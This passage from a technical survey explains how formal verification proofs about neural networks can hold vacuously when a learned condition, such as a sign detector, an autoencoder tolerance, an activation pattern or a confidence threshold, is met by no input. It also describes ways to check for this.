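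The choice of classes may have made this worse. In the dataset's usual numbering, the first ten classes include eight speed limits, which differ only in the number on the sign. At 16 by 16 pixels, that number is a few pixels high. The stop sign, which has a distinctive shape, comes later in the list.

This explains why a detector never answers "yes" on photographs, but not why it never does so on any possible input. One possible explanation for that is the network's small size. A traffic-sign detector's decision depends on the five units of its last hidden layer, whose values are never negative because they are ReLUs. If every unit's weight toward "yes" is smaller than its weight toward "no", and the constant term for "yes" is also smaller than the one for "no", then the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is below zero for every input, whatever the earlier layers compute.

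With random weights, five differences are all negative in about one network in 32, and ten are all negative in about one in 1,024. Chance alone therefore can't explain why all 50 detectors are silent. But training on data in which almost every answer is "no" pushes these differences down, and a layer with five units has fewer differences that could stay positive. Anyone with the network files can test for this by reading six numbers per detector. The test can confirm that a detector is silent but can't rule it out, since a detector may also be silent for less obvious reasons. Retraining with wider layers on the same images would help separate the effect of network size from that of resolution.

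Finally, the region may surround a photograph without a sign, in which case silence is correct.

If the runs of P1 covered all real-valued inputs, they included every image at every scale, so neither mismatched scaling nor an input region without signs can explain the proofs. The cause would then have to be in the detectors or in the translation. If the code set narrower bounds, all four causes remain possible.

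### Detectors that fire but miss real signs

A detector that fires somewhere in the region may still miss many of the signs it was meant to recognize. Even if the proof as a whole isn't vacuous, the property holds only vacuously for the signs the detector misses.

The wording of a property can hide its dependence on the detector. Xie and colleagues introduce P1 in English as "If the input image is of class c", but the formula begins with the condition that the detector fires. They acknowledge in a footnote that a network decides the class, not the actual label. The two versions therefore differ on every image that the detector gets wrong. The formula requires less than the English sentence when the detector misses a sign, and more when it fires on a red billboard. In the second case, a counterexample may reveal a fault in the detector rather than the controller.

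No query to the verifier can measure missed signs, because the solver has no definition of a sign apart from the detector. Labeled images can. The engineer collects images that people have marked as showing a stop sign, runs the detector on each, and computes the share on which it fires, known as its recall. She can also run the controller on the same images. Here is a made-up result for 1,000 images that show a stop sign:

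| | Controller does not accelerate | Controller accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 900 | 0 |
| Detector is silent | 50 | 50 |

The detector's recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points if the images are a random sample. The stop-sign property can be true on a region that contains all of these images, and its proof would not be vacuous. Yet the controller accelerates at 5% of the stop signs, and the detector misses every one of those signs.

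If the two networks' mistakes were independent, the detector would fire on about 45 of those 50 images, and each of the 45 would be a counterexample. The hidden failures in the table come from images that both networks get wrong. Recall alone is therefore not enough, and the engineer should also check what the controller does on the signs the detector misses. The labels already show which images contain a sign, so she doesn't need the detector for this check.

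Evaluations should also report recall separately for conditions such as distance, weather and lighting. If 40 of the 1,000 signs are faded and the detector misses exactly those, its recall is 96%, but the proof establishes nothing about how the car responds to faded signs.

The traffic-sign experiment's test set has about 290 images per class on average. If a detector fired on none of the images of its own class, the 3/n rule would put its recall below about 1% with 95% confidence, assuming those images are representative. This would support the paper's statement that the detectors did not recognize the correct class, but it would not prove that P1 passed vacuously, because the detector might still fire on other inputs.

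A verifier usually checks a region around each labeled image, not just the image itself. For each labeled sign, an engineer can therefore check whether the detector fires on all of the surrounding region, part of it, or none of it. If a verifier proves a positive lower bound on the detector's score over the region, the detector fires on all of it, and a proof of the stop-sign property then constrains the controller on every input in that region.

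### Concepts from a vision-language model

Later research on neuro-symbolic verification has also taken other directions. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) studies the robustness of systems in which a network extracts symbols from raw data and a second component reasons with them. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) is closer to specification networks but avoids training a separate detector for each concept. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which represents both pictures and text as lists of 512 numbers.

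The concept "metallic" is represented by the average of CLIP's representations of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine similarity between that average and CLIP's representation of the image, which measures how closely their directions match. The basic condition compares the strengths of two concepts, for example "wheels is stronger than ears". This method can be applied to a different image classifier by fitting a linear map (plus a constant shift) from the classifier's internal representation of an image to CLIP's.

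Mangal and colleagues tested these conditions on labeled images before verification. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 images in ten classes, and people have annotated each image with 18 attributes. For each class, the researchers measured how often the expected comparisons held on test images. For trucks the rates were consistently high, except for comparisons that involved the concept "text". They then verified only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images. This guards against conditions that don't match their names. The report of the traffic-sign experiment describes no similar check.

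The verification covered boxes in the classifier's internal representation rather than all possible images, because most possible images are meaningless and lead to useless counterexamples. The box for the class "truck" lets each of the representation's 512 numbers range from its lowest to its highest value among the images that the classifier labels as trucks. The main properties have the form "if the classifier outputs truck, then wheels is stronger than ears". The images that define the box satisfy the antecedent, so every such property has witnesses from the start.

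A box can have witnesses and still cover very little. Mangal and colleagues also tried smaller boxes, each built from images that activate the same pattern of neurons. In three of these, two for trucks and one for cars, every property held, but each of the three contained only one input. More generally, they report that their properties hold only in small regions.

Their language can also put the concept in the antecedent, as in "if the image has ears, the classifier does not output truck". Trucks don't have ears, so a box built from truck images is no longer guaranteed to contain an input that satisfies the antecedent. This property therefore needs an antecedent query, as P1 does.

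## Autoencoders and activation patterns as conditions

A proof about every possible image mostly covers images that no camera will ever take. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network never meets such inputs in normal operation, so there is no reason to require any particular behavior on them. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), object that checking such inputs wastes effort and produces false reports of violations.

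Small regions around known images exclude the noise, but they are too small to contain new data. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that any two MNIST images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by well over 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2021 verification competition's benchmarks allowed changes of at most 0.05. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that even regions allowing a change of 0.2 contain none of the test images.

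Some researchers therefore use a network to determine which inputs a property covers, as in "if x resembles the data, then the controller behaves well". The antecedent of such a property is a learned condition, so these properties also need an antecedent query.

### The autoencoder property P2

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. The compression relies on regularities in the training images, so the network tends to reproduce similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between an input and its reproduction is the reconstruction error, and a large error is a common sign that the input is unlike the training data.

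Xie and colleagues built this into a property they call P2:

if d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε and f classifies x as c, then conf > δ.

g is the autoencoder, f is the classifier, and d is the largest difference in any single pixel. The tolerance ε sets how closely the autoencoder must reproduce an image for the image to satisfy the condition. To compute the confidence conf, the sum of the other classes' scores is divided by the number of classes and subtracted from the score for class c. With ten classes, a score of 12 for c and 1 for each of the others gives 12 − 0.9 = 11.1. conf is not a probability, and multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies conf by ten without changing any classification.

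The experiments combined ten tolerances, from 0.05 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01, with twenty confidence levels, from 1 to 20. They ran all 200 combinations on digits and traffic signs with five sets of networks each, for a total of 2,000 tasks. The digits were shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The classifier and the autoencoder each had a single hidden layer of ten units, so the autoencoder had to rebuild a digit's 196 pixels from ten numbers. The verifier found a counterexample in every task.

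### What the counterexamples establish

Every task produced a counterexample to P2. A counterexample must meet the property's antecedent, so the antecedent was satisfiable in every task and P2 was never vacuously satisfied.

The most informative result is at ε = 0.05 and δ = 1. If the autoencoder reproduces an input to within 0.05, it also does so to within every larger tolerance, and a confidence of at most 1 is also too low for every higher δ. For a given pair of networks and class, a counterexample at these values is therefore a counterexample for all 200 combinations of ε and δ. This makes the 2,000 failures much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate experiments would be.

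To see what the autoencoder contributed, Xie and colleagues removed it and checked "if f classifies x as c, then conf > δ" on the digit networks. The counterexamples were often random noise, and they could not find one that looked close to the original data. The two counterexamples to P2 that they show look much more like digits. This compares only a few selected images by eye, but the difference is expected. Every counterexample to P2 also violates the simpler property, so adding the autoencoder created no new violations but kept the solver from stopping at the first noise image it found.

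The counterexamples don't show how many real digits meet the condition, and the paper gives no figure. The condition is strict because it limits the largest error in any pixel. If an autoencoder reproduces 195 pixels perfectly and is off by 0.2 on the last, its average error is about 0.001, but the image fails the condition at every tolerance in the grid. Errors of that size seem likely at the edges of pen strokes when the autoencoder compresses the whole digit into ten numbers. An engineer can run the autoencoder on the test images and count how many fall within the tolerance.

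### A tolerance that selects nothing

Such a condition can become empty abruptly, as in the following example with one input. Let the region R run from 0.5 to 1, and let the autoencoder compute g(x) = x − 0.2. The reconstruction error is 0.2 for every input in R.

With ε = 0.19, no input meets the condition, so P2 passes for any classifier and any confidence level. With ε = 0.2, every input meets it (rounding aside), so P2 has to hold on the whole region. No tolerance selects only part of the region, because the autoencoder has the same reconstruction error on every input. It has therefore learned nothing about which inputs are typical.

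Lowering ε always makes P2 easier to prove, because fewer inputs have to satisfy the consequent. An engineer whose proof fails at 0.2 might reasonably try 0.19 to focus on more typical inputs. If the proof then succeeds because no input in the region meets the condition, it would also succeed for a classifier with random weights. She can check for this by computing the smallest reconstruction error in the region and reporting it next to ε. The condition is empty exactly when ε is below that value.

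A second autoencoder, g(x) = 0.8x, has an error of 0.2x, which rises from 0.1 to 0.2 across the region. With ε = 0.15, the condition selects inputs up to 0.75, or half the region. Some inputs satisfy the condition, but it selects dim inputs over bright ones regardless of which are more common in the data.

### Conditions on the network's own neurons

Geng, Le and colleagues defined the condition on the neurons of the network being verified. Images of the same class tend to turn many of the same ReLU neurons on and off, even when their pixels differ a great deal. A neural activation pattern specifies which neurons must be on and which must be off, and leaves the rest free. The property is "if x follows the pattern for class c, then the network outputs c".

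They mine a pattern from the training images of a class, one neuron at a time:

1. Run every training image of the class through the network and count how often each neuron is on.
2. If a neuron is on for at least a chosen share of the images, such as 99%, require it to be on.
3. If it is off for at least that share, require it to be off.
4. Otherwise, leave it free.

The required share, which I will call the agreement threshold, works in an unexpected direction.

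Lowering it lets more neurons qualify, so the pattern becomes stricter and fewer images follow it. The table gives the results for two digits on the MNIST test images.

| Agreement threshold | Images of 1 that follow the pattern for 1 | Other digits that follow it | Images of 5 that follow the pattern for 5 | Other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 | 874 of 892 (98%) | 32 |
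| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 | 677 (76%) | 1 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 | 226 (25%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 | 24 (3%) | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1, however far the input is from any known image. The proof is not vacuous, because 959 test images of real handwritten digits follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in this dataset, though it leaves out 176 of the test images that people labeled as 1.

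### How 200 neurons can leave no input

The witnesses in the table come from counting, and the mining method does not guarantee that any exist. The method checks that 99% of the images agree on each neuron separately, but the share that agree on all the neurons together could be much lower.

Suppose there are 100 training images and 200 neurons, and each neuron has its required state on 99 of the images. Each neuron then has one exception, and the 200 exceptions could be spread so that every image has two, in which case no training image follows the pattern. With fewer than 100 neurons this could not happen, because there would be fewer exceptions than images.

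It is also possible that no input follows the pattern, whether it is in the training data or not. Let the region run from 0 to 100, with training inputs at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 99.5. Divide the region into 100 pieces of length 1, and give each piece two neurons that compute

ReLU(|x − m| − 0.5),

where m is the middle of the piece. Earlier units can compute the absolute value, as in the first small detector. Both neurons are off inside their piece and on everywhere else, so each of the 200 is on for 99 of the 100 training inputs, and the mining method requires all of them to be on. But every input from 0 to 100 lies in some piece, where two neurons are off. If the method also fixes some of the earlier units, the pattern only becomes stricter. The property "if x follows the pattern, the class is c" then passes whatever the output layer does.

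Real patterns are far from this extreme. The 2024 paper reports a pattern for the digit 0 that fixes 751 of the network's 1,024 hidden neurons, and 79.5% of the training images follow it. If each neuron had exceptions on 1% of the images, independently of the others, only about 0.05% of the images would follow the pattern. The actual share is higher presumably because many neurons have fewer exceptions than the threshold allows and the exceptions fall on the same unusual images.

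Even so, 79.5% falls short of the 2022 paper's formal definition, which requires at least 99% of a class's training images to follow a pattern with threshold 0.99 in full. That requirement would rule out a pattern that no input follows, but the authors acknowledge that their mining method only approximates the definition. The method does guarantee a witness at a threshold of 1.00, where every training image of the class follows the pattern. On CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs, they found no pattern at that threshold, presumably because no neuron had the same state on every image of a class.

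### Whether anyone checks that a pattern can be met

Geng and colleagues use a sanity check called non-ambiguity, which requires that no input follow the patterns of two different classes. At a threshold of 1.00 the check failed, and for any two digit patterns they could construct an input that follows both. At 0.99 they proved non-ambiguity for every pair. But a pattern that no input follows would also pass this check, since it can't overlap with any other pattern, and it would satisfy the main property too.

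The risk is greater when they combine a pattern with a small region around one image. They took seven digit images near which the network was known to make mistakes, and tested whether it could still make one on a nearby input that follows the pattern. With a threshold of 0.99, they proved that it could not for six of the seven images, even when every pixel could change by 0.3.

If the original image follows the pattern, it is a witness and the proof is not vacuous. But the definition requires only that the network classify the image correctly, and 16% to 29% of the test images, depending on the digit, don't follow their own digit's pattern at 0.99. The paper's main text doesn't report whether the seven images follow the pattern. Running each one through the network once and comparing the neuron activations with the pattern would show whether it does.

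On CIFAR10, with changes of up to 0.12 per pixel, the number of proofs rose from none of seven at a threshold of 0.99 to two at 0.95 and three at 0.90. We can't tell from the number of proofs alone whether the stricter patterns excluded the misclassified inputs and kept the good ones, or excluded everything.

The antecedent query is easier for a pattern than for most learned conditions, because the verifier doesn't need a case split for any neuron that the pattern fixes. If the pattern fixes every neuron, a single linear program decides whether any input follows it. The pattern for 0 leaves 273 neurons free, so the query could still be hard in the worst case, but a training image that follows the pattern shows that the antecedent can be satisfied, without any solver.

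### What coarsening changes

Many of the neurons in a mined pattern are unnecessary for the proof. The 2024 paper removes them with a procedure called Coarsen. It first proves the property for the full pattern, then frees one neuron at a time and runs the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays free. Otherwise, the procedure constrains it again. This takes about one verifier run per neuron.

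| Digit | Fixed neurons before | Fixed neurons after | Test images covered before | Test images covered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The coverage before coarsening is lower than in the 2022 paper, which reports 84% for the digit 1 at the same threshold. That paper used two digit networks and does not specify which one its coverage figures describe, so the difference may be due to the network used. A faster variant frees random groups of neurons at once. For the digit 0, it needed 33 verifier runs instead of 751 and reached 93% coverage.

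Coarsening a pattern makes vacuity less likely because freeing a neuron can only let more inputs follow the pattern. Any witness for the original pattern is still a witness afterward, and at 98.8% coverage the property applies to almost every test image of a 0. Adding neurons to the pattern makes vacuity more likely. Geng and colleagues note that a stricter pattern can only make the proof more likely to succeed. However, if the pattern is so strict that no input follows it, the property holds vacuously.

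However, the procedure can't repair a pattern that was empty for a bad reason. Suppose the network never outputs c. Any input that followed the pattern for c would then be a counterexample, so the property can pass only if no input follows the pattern. Coarsen keeps only changes that preserve the proof, so the smaller pattern it returns as minimal would also be empty.

The 2024 paper says that a pattern should cover a significant amount of data, but its formal requirements for a specification can be met even if no input matches the pattern. In practice, the coverage figures serve the purpose of an antecedent query, and they also show that the condition holds on images of the right class. A proof about a pattern published without a coverage figure lacks the evidence that the property doesn't hold vacuously.

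### Witnesses that are noise

A condition can also fail by holding on inputs unrelated to the concept. The antecedent query then returns a witness, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the proof concerns real images.

In a simple example, each image has two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and in every training image the two values are equal and lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If an autoencoder replaces both pixels with their average, its error is half the difference between them, so it reproduces the training images perfectly. It also reproduces (0, 0) and (1, 1) perfectly, although no training image is nearly that dark or bright. With ε = 0.05, the condition selects a diagonal band that covers 19% of the square of possible images, mostly outside the range of the data. A verifier may well return the all-black image as a witness.

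The same can happen with a stop-sign detector that misses every photograph but fires on some noise. The engineer learns nothing about the photographs from a proof or a counterexample that concerns only that noise.

The simplest precaution is to look at the witness, the input found to satisfy the antecedent. If it is noise, an engineer can exclude a small region around it and search for another, but there may be practically endless noise to exclude. Restricting the search to realistic images from the start is more efficient.

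### Searching with a generative model

A generative model is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. If it is trained well, most codes produce images that resemble the training data. Toledo and colleagues used such models in DFV, a method they presented at the software engineering conference ASE 2021. DFV learns a generative model G from unlabeled data, places G in front of the network under verification, and restates the property in terms of the latent code. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) calls DFV the first method of its kind for verification and finding counterexamples.

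The engineer can use the same construction to search for witnesses, by looking for a code z with g(G(z)) > 0 instead of an image x with g(x) > 0. If the search succeeds, G(z) is an image on which the detector fires, and it probably looks more like a photograph than like noise. Existing tools can run this query because G and g together form a longer network. If the code is shorter than the image, the search also has fewer variables.

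Toledo and colleagues tested DFV with seven tools, two networks and 93 generative models. The counterexamples were much more representative of the data than those found without a generative model, though the results varied with the domain and the model. Every counterexample is also a witness, so the finding should carry over to searches for witnesses.

Restricting the inputs in this way can make a property vacuous that wasn't vacuous before. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* gives an example in its appendix about pictures of clothes, where the antecedent is the network's own classification. If the network classifies a picture as a sneaker, its score for "sneaker" must be further from its score for "shirt" than from its score for "sandal". If the generative model never learned to generate sneakers, the network may never classify any of the model's pictures as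 a sneaker, and the property then passes vacuously. The engineer therefore has to rerun the antecedent query with the generative model in place.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow model, a generative model that maps each image to exactly one latent code and back. The model also assigns each image a probability density, which measures how typical the image is. The engineer can therefore restrict the search to the most typical images and choose how much of the probability to include. *VeriFlow* designs the model so that a verifier can describe this set in the latent space with linear constraints.

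Abu Zaid and colleagues tested their flow-model method on digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, using a confidence property much like that of Xie and colleagues. The counterexamples were noise without the flow model, but looked like a 7 and an 8 when the search was restricted to the most typical 1% of inputs. They note that autoencoders give similar-looking results but don't offer the same control over how probable the inputs are.

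A constructed example shows what this control adds. Suppose the code is a single number z with probability density ½e^(−|z|), and the model produces x = 0.5 + 0.1z. The most typical share q of the inputs is those with |z| ≤ −ln(1 − q). A detector that fires when x > 0.7 fires only when z > 2.

- For the most typical 1%, |z| is at most 0.01, so the detector never fires.
- For the most typical 99%, |z| can reach 4.6, so the detector can fire.
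- The first witnesses appear once the set includes slightly more than 86% of the probability.

A search within the most typical 1% leaves out 99% of the model's probability, so finding no witness there is weak evidence that none exists. The engineer can enlarge the set step by step until the search finds one. If a verifier proves that the detector never fires on a set with probability q, then the detector fires with probability at most 1 − q according to the model. In the example, the detector never fires on the most typical 86%, so its firing probability is at most 14%. The true value is 6.8%.

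Flow models and verifiers don't yet scale well together. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that a complete verifier, Marabou, could handle deeper classifiers but reached its 200-second time limit when they enlarged the set of inputs. A tool that only computes bounds took 20 milliseconds on the same task. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that earlier work also assumed generative models built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. It proposes a method for models with curved activation functions, which starts from a rough approximation of the curves and refines it where necessary.

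### The generator is another unverified network

One objection is that this replaces one untrusted network with two. Nobody has proved that the generative model produces all realistic images, or only realistic ones. A proof over its outputs covers only the images it can generate, which may not include faded stop signs if those were rare in its training data.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* accepts the limitation but argues that the method is still useful. When a proof fails, an engineer can use the counterexample to judge whether the tested network or the generative model is at fault. If the counterexample is an unrealistic image, it points to inputs on which the generative model needs more training. A successful proof covers a large class of inputs.

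This answer is convincing for counterexamples but weaker for proofs, which come with no image to inspect. If the model generates no faded signs, a successful proof won't reveal the gap. Similarly, a poor generative model can't produce a false witness, because the engineer can run the image through the detector and look at it herself. But if the search finds no witness, the detector may not fire on any realistic image, or the model may be unable to generate the images on which it does.

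The search for an input that triggers the detector should therefore still start with labeled photographs. If the detector fires on none of them, a generative model can produce images that the collection lacks, before a verifier searches the whole region.

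## Confidence thresholds as conditions

Some properties use a classifier's own confidence as their condition. If the network is confident about an input, it must assign the same class to every similar input. The network under verification therefore acts as its own detector, which fires on x when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold κ. A network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies the property vacuously. In Xie and colleagues' property P2, confidence was in the consequent, so a network with low confidence failed.

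### Why global robustness needs a condition

A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same class to everything within a distance ε of that input. This establishes nothing about inputs further away. The obvious global version requires every two inputs closer than ε to get the same class, but no useful classifier can satisfy it. If a network outputs "cat" in one part of a connected region and "dog" in another, inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, so the network satisfies the global version only if it gives the whole region one class.

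Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, proposed a weaker requirement for classifiers that detect spam and malicious websites. If the classifier rates a sample as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.98, an attacker should not be able to make the sample look benign by changing only features that take almost no effort to change. Samples near the decision boundary may still change class. One of their classifiers detects websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. The only such feature in this classifier is whether the site uses a hash function from a known list, because an attacker can rename the function.

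Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, extended this idea to neural networks in general. Their property reads:

for all x and x′: if x and x′ differ by at most ε in every feature, and conf(f(x)) > κ, then f gives x and x′ the same class.

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. The confidence conf(f(x)) is the largest of these numbers. The fairness version compares inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and are otherwise alike.

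### Comparing two copies of the network

The property compares two runs of the same network, but most verifiers handle only one. Athavale and colleagues therefore join two copies of the network into a larger one that takes both x and x′ as input. A counterexample is a pair of similar inputs for which the first copy's confidence exceeds κ and the two copies predict different classes. The verifier they use, Marabou, has no constraint for "different classes", so they run separate queries for each class the first copy might predict.

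Marabou also can't handle softmax, which contains exponentials. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the gap between the two logits. This curve is replaced with 35 straight segments that stay within 0.005 of it.

With more classes, the other logits matter too, and the tool keeps only the largest of them. It assumes the worst case, in which all the others are equally large, and so underestimates the confidence. For n classes, the error from this step is at most

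(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)².

The amount subtracted from κ is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. Certifying a three-class network at κ = 0.95 therefore requires running the query at about 0.78. A ten-class network would require 0.45, but the method's guarantee holds only when the approximate confidence is above 0.5. The method is limited to networks with two to five outputs.

They tested it on small networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on four public datasets about people: German Credit (loan risk), Adult (income), Law School (bar exam results) and COMPAS (the risk that a defendant will reoffend). For German Credit, they found counterexamples to robustness at thresholds below 0.7 and proofs above 0.75. For the other three networks, they report proofs for confidence values above 0.5, each in 50 seconds or less.

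The fairness results were more mixed. The German Credit network passed for gender and for age at κ = 0.5. The COMPAS network failed for gender at every threshold. For ethnicity it failed at 0.99 and passed at 0.999, after almost three hours of computation.

### A search that always finds a threshold

Athavale and colleagues also search for the smallest κ at which a network passes. They start at 0.5. If the property fails there, they try 0.75, halfway to 1, and keep halving the remaining interval until they have found κ to the nearest 0.05. For German Credit, the search returned 0.75 after 45 seconds.

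Halving works because raising κ only makes the property easier to satisfy, as lowering the autoencoder's tolerance does in P2. A network that passes at 0.75 therefore also passes at 0.8. Once κ reaches the highest confidence the network attains anywhere in the region, no input meets the condition and the property holds vacuously. Softmax never quite reaches 1, so every network passes at κ = 1, and the search always ends with a threshold, however bad the network is.

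If a two-class network's logits never differ by more than 2, its confidence is at most 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.881, so it passes at κ = 0.89 whatever its weights are.

The search can reach a threshold in very different ways, as two constructed networks with this limit show. Each has one input between 0 and 1 and changes class at 0.5. In the gradual network, the gap grows steadily from 0 at the boundary to 2 at both ends of the region. In the steep network, it reaches 2 within 0.005 of the boundary and stays there. The property compares inputs up to 0.1 apart.

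| κ | Gradual: share of region above κ | Gradual: result | Steep: share of region above κ | Steep: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 90% | fails | 99.9% | fails |
| 0.60 | 80% | passes | 99.8% | fails |
| 0.75 | 45% | passes | 99.5% | fails |
| 0.88 | 0.4% | passes | 99.0% | fails |
| 0.89 | 0% | passes | 0% | passes |

The search returns 0.6 for the gradual network, a real guarantee that covers 80% of the region. For the steep network it returns 0.9, but here the search has failed. The steep network can switch from one class to the other, at its highest possible confidence both times, when the input moves by 0.01, so the 0.9 threshold does not show that the network is robust when it is confident.

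A coarse search can also return a threshold that the network's confidence never reaches. If a network is robust above a confidence of 0.86 and its highest confidence is 0.88, a search to the nearest 0.05 may return 0.9. A finer search would return a threshold between 0.86 and 0.88, and the guarantee would then apply to some inputs.

### What the 2024 results leave open

Athavale and colleagues warn under "Threats to Validity" that requiring high confidence "can make low-confidence networks vacuously safe". They respond that nobody wants an accurate network with low confidence, and they leave the problem to research on calibration, which tries to make a network's confidence match how often it is right. They don't report whether any input exceeds the thresholds they found.

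With two classes, the confidence is always at least 0.5 and equals 0.5 only on the decision boundary. The fairness proofs for German Credit at a threshold of 0.5 therefore apply to practically every possible applicant and need no check for vacuity.

The COMPAS proof at 0.999 is more doubtful. The real network had a confidence of 0.969 on the counterexample that Marabou found, so that input is a witness for every threshold below 0.969, but not for 0.999. To exceed 0.999, the winning logit has to be at least 6.9 above each of the others, since ln(0.999/0.001) is about 6.9. The network may do this for many defendants or for none. A first check would be to run it on the records in the dataset.

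The German Credit property may also hold vacuously at the 0.75 threshold. The counterexamples at lower thresholds show only that the network's confidence can reach roughly 0.7.

The robustness proofs for Adult may carry little information for a different reason. Distances ε from 0.001 to 1.0 were tested. If a two-class network passes with a confidence threshold just above 0.5 even at the largest distance, changes to its numeric features can hardly ever change its answer. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so always predicting the lower income would be right about 75% of the time, and this network is right 77% of the time. It may predict the lower income for nearly everyone, much like the controller that brakes on every image. Counting how often it outputs each class would show whether it does, but an antecedent query would not, because the condition is easy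 to satisfy.

### Checking that some input attains the threshold

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* and checked whether any input attains the thresholds the search returned. They point out that the 2024 paper had not done this.

Their networks consist of logic gates instead of neurons. Each gate reads two bits and outputs one, and training chooses which of the 16 possible two-input operations it performs. A row of bits encodes each numeric feature, such as age, and the number of 1s in the row indicates which bucket the value falls into. The output bits form one block per class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most 1s. The confidence is that block's share of all the 1s in the output. If that block has 150 and the other blocks have 50 in total, the confidence is 0.75.

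Because everything in such a network is a bit, the whole question becomes a logical formula without any approximation. The formula contains:

- two copies of the network, with a clause for each gate's behavior;
- constraints that make both inputs valid, so that, for example, a person has exactly one marital status;
- the limit on how far the two inputs may differ;
- the condition that the first copy's confidence exceeds κ;
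- the condition that the copies choose different classes.

The encoding sorts the output bits to compare numbers of 1s, since a sorted row contains at least k 1s exactly when its kth bit is 1. Kissat, a standard solver, then searches for a counterexample.

The antecedent query contains only the first copy and the confidence condition, so it's a smaller formula than the original. Its answer is also free of the rounding problems that affect ordinary networks near a threshold.

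Kresse and colleagues used the same four datasets and added Adult-5, a version of the income task with five income brackets instead of two. For each dataset they trained networks of six sizes, with three layers of 50 to 300 gates and five random seeds per size. They searched for the smallest passing κ to a precision of 0.05.

The fairness experiments compared pairs of people who could differ only in the sensitive attribute. For gender and ethnicity, the paper reports that at least one input attains each threshold found, so none of these thresholds excludes every input. The search finished within the eight-hour limit for every network except the German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. For one small German Credit network, the paper also reports that age does not change the class at any confidence, so age needs no threshold there.

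The robustness experiments produced empty thresholds. In these experiments, ε is the number of buckets by which each numeric feature may shift. The plotted thresholds for Adult and Adult-5 are marked to show whether valid inputs attain them for all five networks, some or none. For Adult at ε = 4 and ε = 5, no valid input attains the threshold for any network. For Adult-5 at the same values, valid inputs attain it for at least some of the networks.

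The Adult dataset has three numeric features with at most 20 buckets each, so at ε = 4 all three can shift at once, each by at least a fifth of its range. The search settled on a threshold that no input reaches because the property still failed at a threshold at most 0.05 lower. At least one of the network's most confident answers therefore changes under a shift allowed at ε = 4. Without the markers, this threshold would look ordinary on the plot, although the network isn't robust even where it is most confident.

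One valid input is enough to mark a threshold as "attained", and that input may describe a person who is unlikely to exist. The share of real records above the threshold would show how much of the population the guarantee covers.

### Requiring confidence on both inputs

The 2024 definition requires confidence only on x. Suppose a network calls a picture a dog with 95% confidence and, after a change to a few pixels, a cat with 60%. This violates the property. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that the requirement is too strict if the system rejects answers below, say, 80%, because nobody would act on the cat. They propose a symmetric version:

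for all x and x′: if x and x′ differ by at most ε, and both conf(f(x)) > κ and conf(f(x′)) > κ, then f gives them the same class.

The paper illustrates the difference with a network that has one input x and the logits x and 0. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. With ε = 1.5, the original property fails because a confident input at 1.1 is within ε of −0.4, which the network assigns to the other class. The symmetric property holds because confident inputs from different classes are at least about 2.2 apart.

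The symmetric property's antecedent is harder to meet, so more networks satisfy the property. A network that satisfies the original property at some threshold also satisfies the symmetric one at that threshold and all higher thresholds, but the converse does not hold.

The antecedent query gives the same answer for both versions because x′ may equal x, so any confident input paired with itself satisfies the symmetric condition. Such a pair can never violate the property, which makes the query less useful. Suppose a spam filter reaches 99% confidence on ordinary messages but never more than 70% on spam. At κ = 0.8, no two confident inputs have different classes, so the symmetric property holds however easily a change to an ordinary message makes the filter classify it as spam. The query still finds a witness, an ordinary message. For the symmetric version, an engineer needs witnesses from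 at least two classes, and a rare class is the most likely to lack one.

To verify either version on larger networks, the authors built a tool called TwoSafe, which bounds the difference between the two copies layer by layer. Bounding each copy separately would lose the information that x and x′ are close. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

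where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term 0.45a cancels in the difference, which leaves 0.05(b − c), a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

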